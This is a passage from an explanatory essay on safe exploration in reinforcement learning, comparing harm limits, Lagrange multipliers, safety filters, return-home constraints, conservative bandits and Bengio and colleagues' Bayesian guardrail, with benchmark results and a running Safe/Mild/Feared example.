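The multiplier kept harm close to the limit but greatly reduced reward. A four-legged robot that learned to move well without constraints received almost no reward with them.

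The limit also allowed many unsafe steps. The shortest training runs lasted 10 million steps, so an agent that stayed exactly at the limit would have taken 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that standard methods of this type must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. Such agents have no belief that Feared is disastrous before they try it.

### Harm during training in recent benchmarks

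Newer methods still have this problem. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven methods on eight simulated robot tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, again with a limit of 25. The results support the argument against fixed penalties. PPO with harm subtracted from reward ended within the limit on 50% of the task versions, compared with 96% for PPO with a multiplier. But PPO with a multiplier had the highest reward among the safe agents on only 2 of the 24 versions. P3O, which increases its penalty when the agent breaks the limit, had the highest reward among the safe agents on 8 versions, but was safe on only 71%.

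Tomilin and colleagues also measured harm during training for four of the methods, at the easiest level. In one task, a humanoid robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. All four methods ended within the limit on harm, but three exceeded it during training, and P3O's average excess was larger than the harm limit itself. On two navigation tasks, all four methods clearly exceeded the harm limit. The researchers attribute this to the agent having to discover which behaviors are unsafe before it can avoid them.

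*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound on the probability that its agent stays safe. The agent still violated the safety requirements during training, though much less in the later stages. *CAPSULE* (2026) reports far fewer violations than earlier methods, but it counts them in test episodes after each update, so its figures exclude violations during exploration.

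*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit on safety failures at zero. A *safety filter* sits between the agent and its environment. A perfect filter allows an action if the agent could still stay safe forever afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. The paper proves that, with such a filter, any algorithm that normally converges on the best policy will converge on the best safe policy, without any failures in training.

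Oh and colleagues tested this with a simulated car on two tasks. Before each move, one of their filters simulated the move followed by an emergency maneuver, and allowed the move only if the car could come to a safe stop. With this filter, the car had no failures in training, and its final reward was at least as high as with the comparison methods. A second filter, which relied on a neural network's estimate of safety, did not prevent every failure. The first filter worked because a simulator could predict the result of each move and because stopping was known to be safe. They also trained the emergency maneuvers in advance, and the count of zero doesn't include any failures during that earlier training.

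### Keeping a way back

A designer may be able to avoid listing dangers by requiring that the agent remain able to return home. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent seek reward and novelty as usual, provided that it could get home with probability at least δ if recalled at a random moment. They compare the agent to a novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to land safely at any time.

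The agent must have a single plan for returning that is likely to work given its uncertainty. Suppose a rover can drive into a valley with two roads, only one of which leads out, and the rover can't tell which. A way back exists in every world it considers possible, but the rover may still choose the wrong road. A designer also can't just label states or actions as safe, because an action that is safe once may almost certainly trap the agent if it keeps repeating it.

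Checking whether any policy satisfies the rule can take an impractical amount of computation, so Moldovan and Abbeel used a stricter condition that is easier to check. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could only climb slopes of up to 5 degrees.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
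|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater and couldn't explore further, so safety and exploration didn't conflict here. But the best result came with the loosest safety requirement, and it was impossible to guarantee that the rover could return.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a similar rule. The agent enters a new state only if its information about other states indicates that the new state is safe, it can get there safely, and it can return.

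In the irreversible version of the running example, the agent has only a 1% chance of being able to return to Safe after trying Feared, so any reasonable δ forbids Feared and permits Mild. In the reversible version, the agent can always return, so the rule permits a loss of 1,000 on every step. Ray and colleagues object that the rule also forbids good actions that can't be undone.

*Conservative bandits* limit how much reward the agent can lose. The agent has a trusted default action, and with high probability the agent's total reward must always stay above a set share of what the default would have earned by then. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a related constraint, a minimum for expected total reward.

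For example, suppose the agent must keep at least 90% of what Safe would have given it. Each step of Safe then adds 1 to the loss it is allowed. If it treats −7 as Mild's worst plausible reward, it can try Mild from step 17. It can't try Feared until about step 1,010, so the rule excludes Feared from a run of a hundred steps. In the irreversible version, the agent can't later recover what it loses, so the rule has to count an action's losses over the whole remaining run.

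### Bounding harm when the right theory is unknown

Each of these rules depends on the agent's estimate of what could go wrong. That estimate is usually an average over all the theories the agent considers possible, so a theory that correctly predicts disaster may have little effect on it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee vote in which one unknown member is right. A safer approach is to exclude the theories that fit the evidence badly and use the highest estimate of harm among the rest.

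To decide which theories to keep, they rank them by their current probability. A theory stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every theory ranked above it. Call the remaining set *I*^α. Then

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \,\in\, I^{\alpha}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability. A *guardrail* can then reject any action for which the right-hand side exceeds a threshold.

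Suppose an agent is 99% sure that an action is harmless, but gives 1% probability to a second theory under which the action is certain to be disastrous. Averaged over both theories, the chance of harm is 1%. With α at 0.05, the agent drops the second theory and the bound is zero. With α at 0.005, it keeps the theory and the bound is 100%. If the second theory also had a prior probability of 1%, α would have to be below 0.0005 to guarantee with 95% confidence that the agent would keep the theory if it were true. The agent might then have to take many other unlikely theories equally seriously.

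Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a ten-action bandit, which explodes if a reward is too high, to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and deaths were common. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. This experiment gives little reason to prefer the bound in practice, though the average lacks the bound's guarantee. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among the open problems and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behavior.

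### Whether a limit is better than a price

With a limit, a designer doesn't have to decide how much reward would offset a disaster. This helps when people know what accident rate they will accept but can't weigh an accident against reward. But the multiplier still implies a penalty for each disaster, which was 81 in the run of a hundred steps and 899 in the run of a thousand. If a designer had one run of each kind, moving the whole allowance of harm to the longer run would raise total reward without adding harm. Separate limits prevent this because they imply a different penalty for the same disaster in each run.

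A limit above zero also allows some disasters, and small risks at each step can add up to a large one. Bengio and colleagues tested a guardrail that used the true theory to reject any action with more than a 10% chance of an explosion. Agents using it died often. If every action carried exactly a 10% chance, an agent would have about a 93% chance of dying within the 25 steps of a run.

A limit of zero avoids this but can rule out every action. The agent's belief about Mild is a normal distribution, which gives some probability to every possible reward. A rule against any chance of losing 1,000 would therefore exclude Mild as well as Feared, even though the chance that Mild yields −1,000 or less is below one in 10^8,800. Oh and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming known bounds on what can happen, which someone has to supply.

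Another argument is that a good enough learner needs no hard limit. If a disaster would lose more than everything else the agent could gain or lose, the agent can't have low regret unless it avoids the disaster. Safe exploration would then be the same problem as learning with low regret. This is correct if the rewards include the full loss and the agent has enough information to foresee it. Where there are traps, the argument therefore applies only to agents that already have a reliable prior or a mentor.

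For other agents, a limit can help if the designer set the penalty for disaster too low. It helps much less if the agent underestimates the chance of disaster, because an agent that wrongly believes Feared is harmless will also believe that taking it is within the limit.
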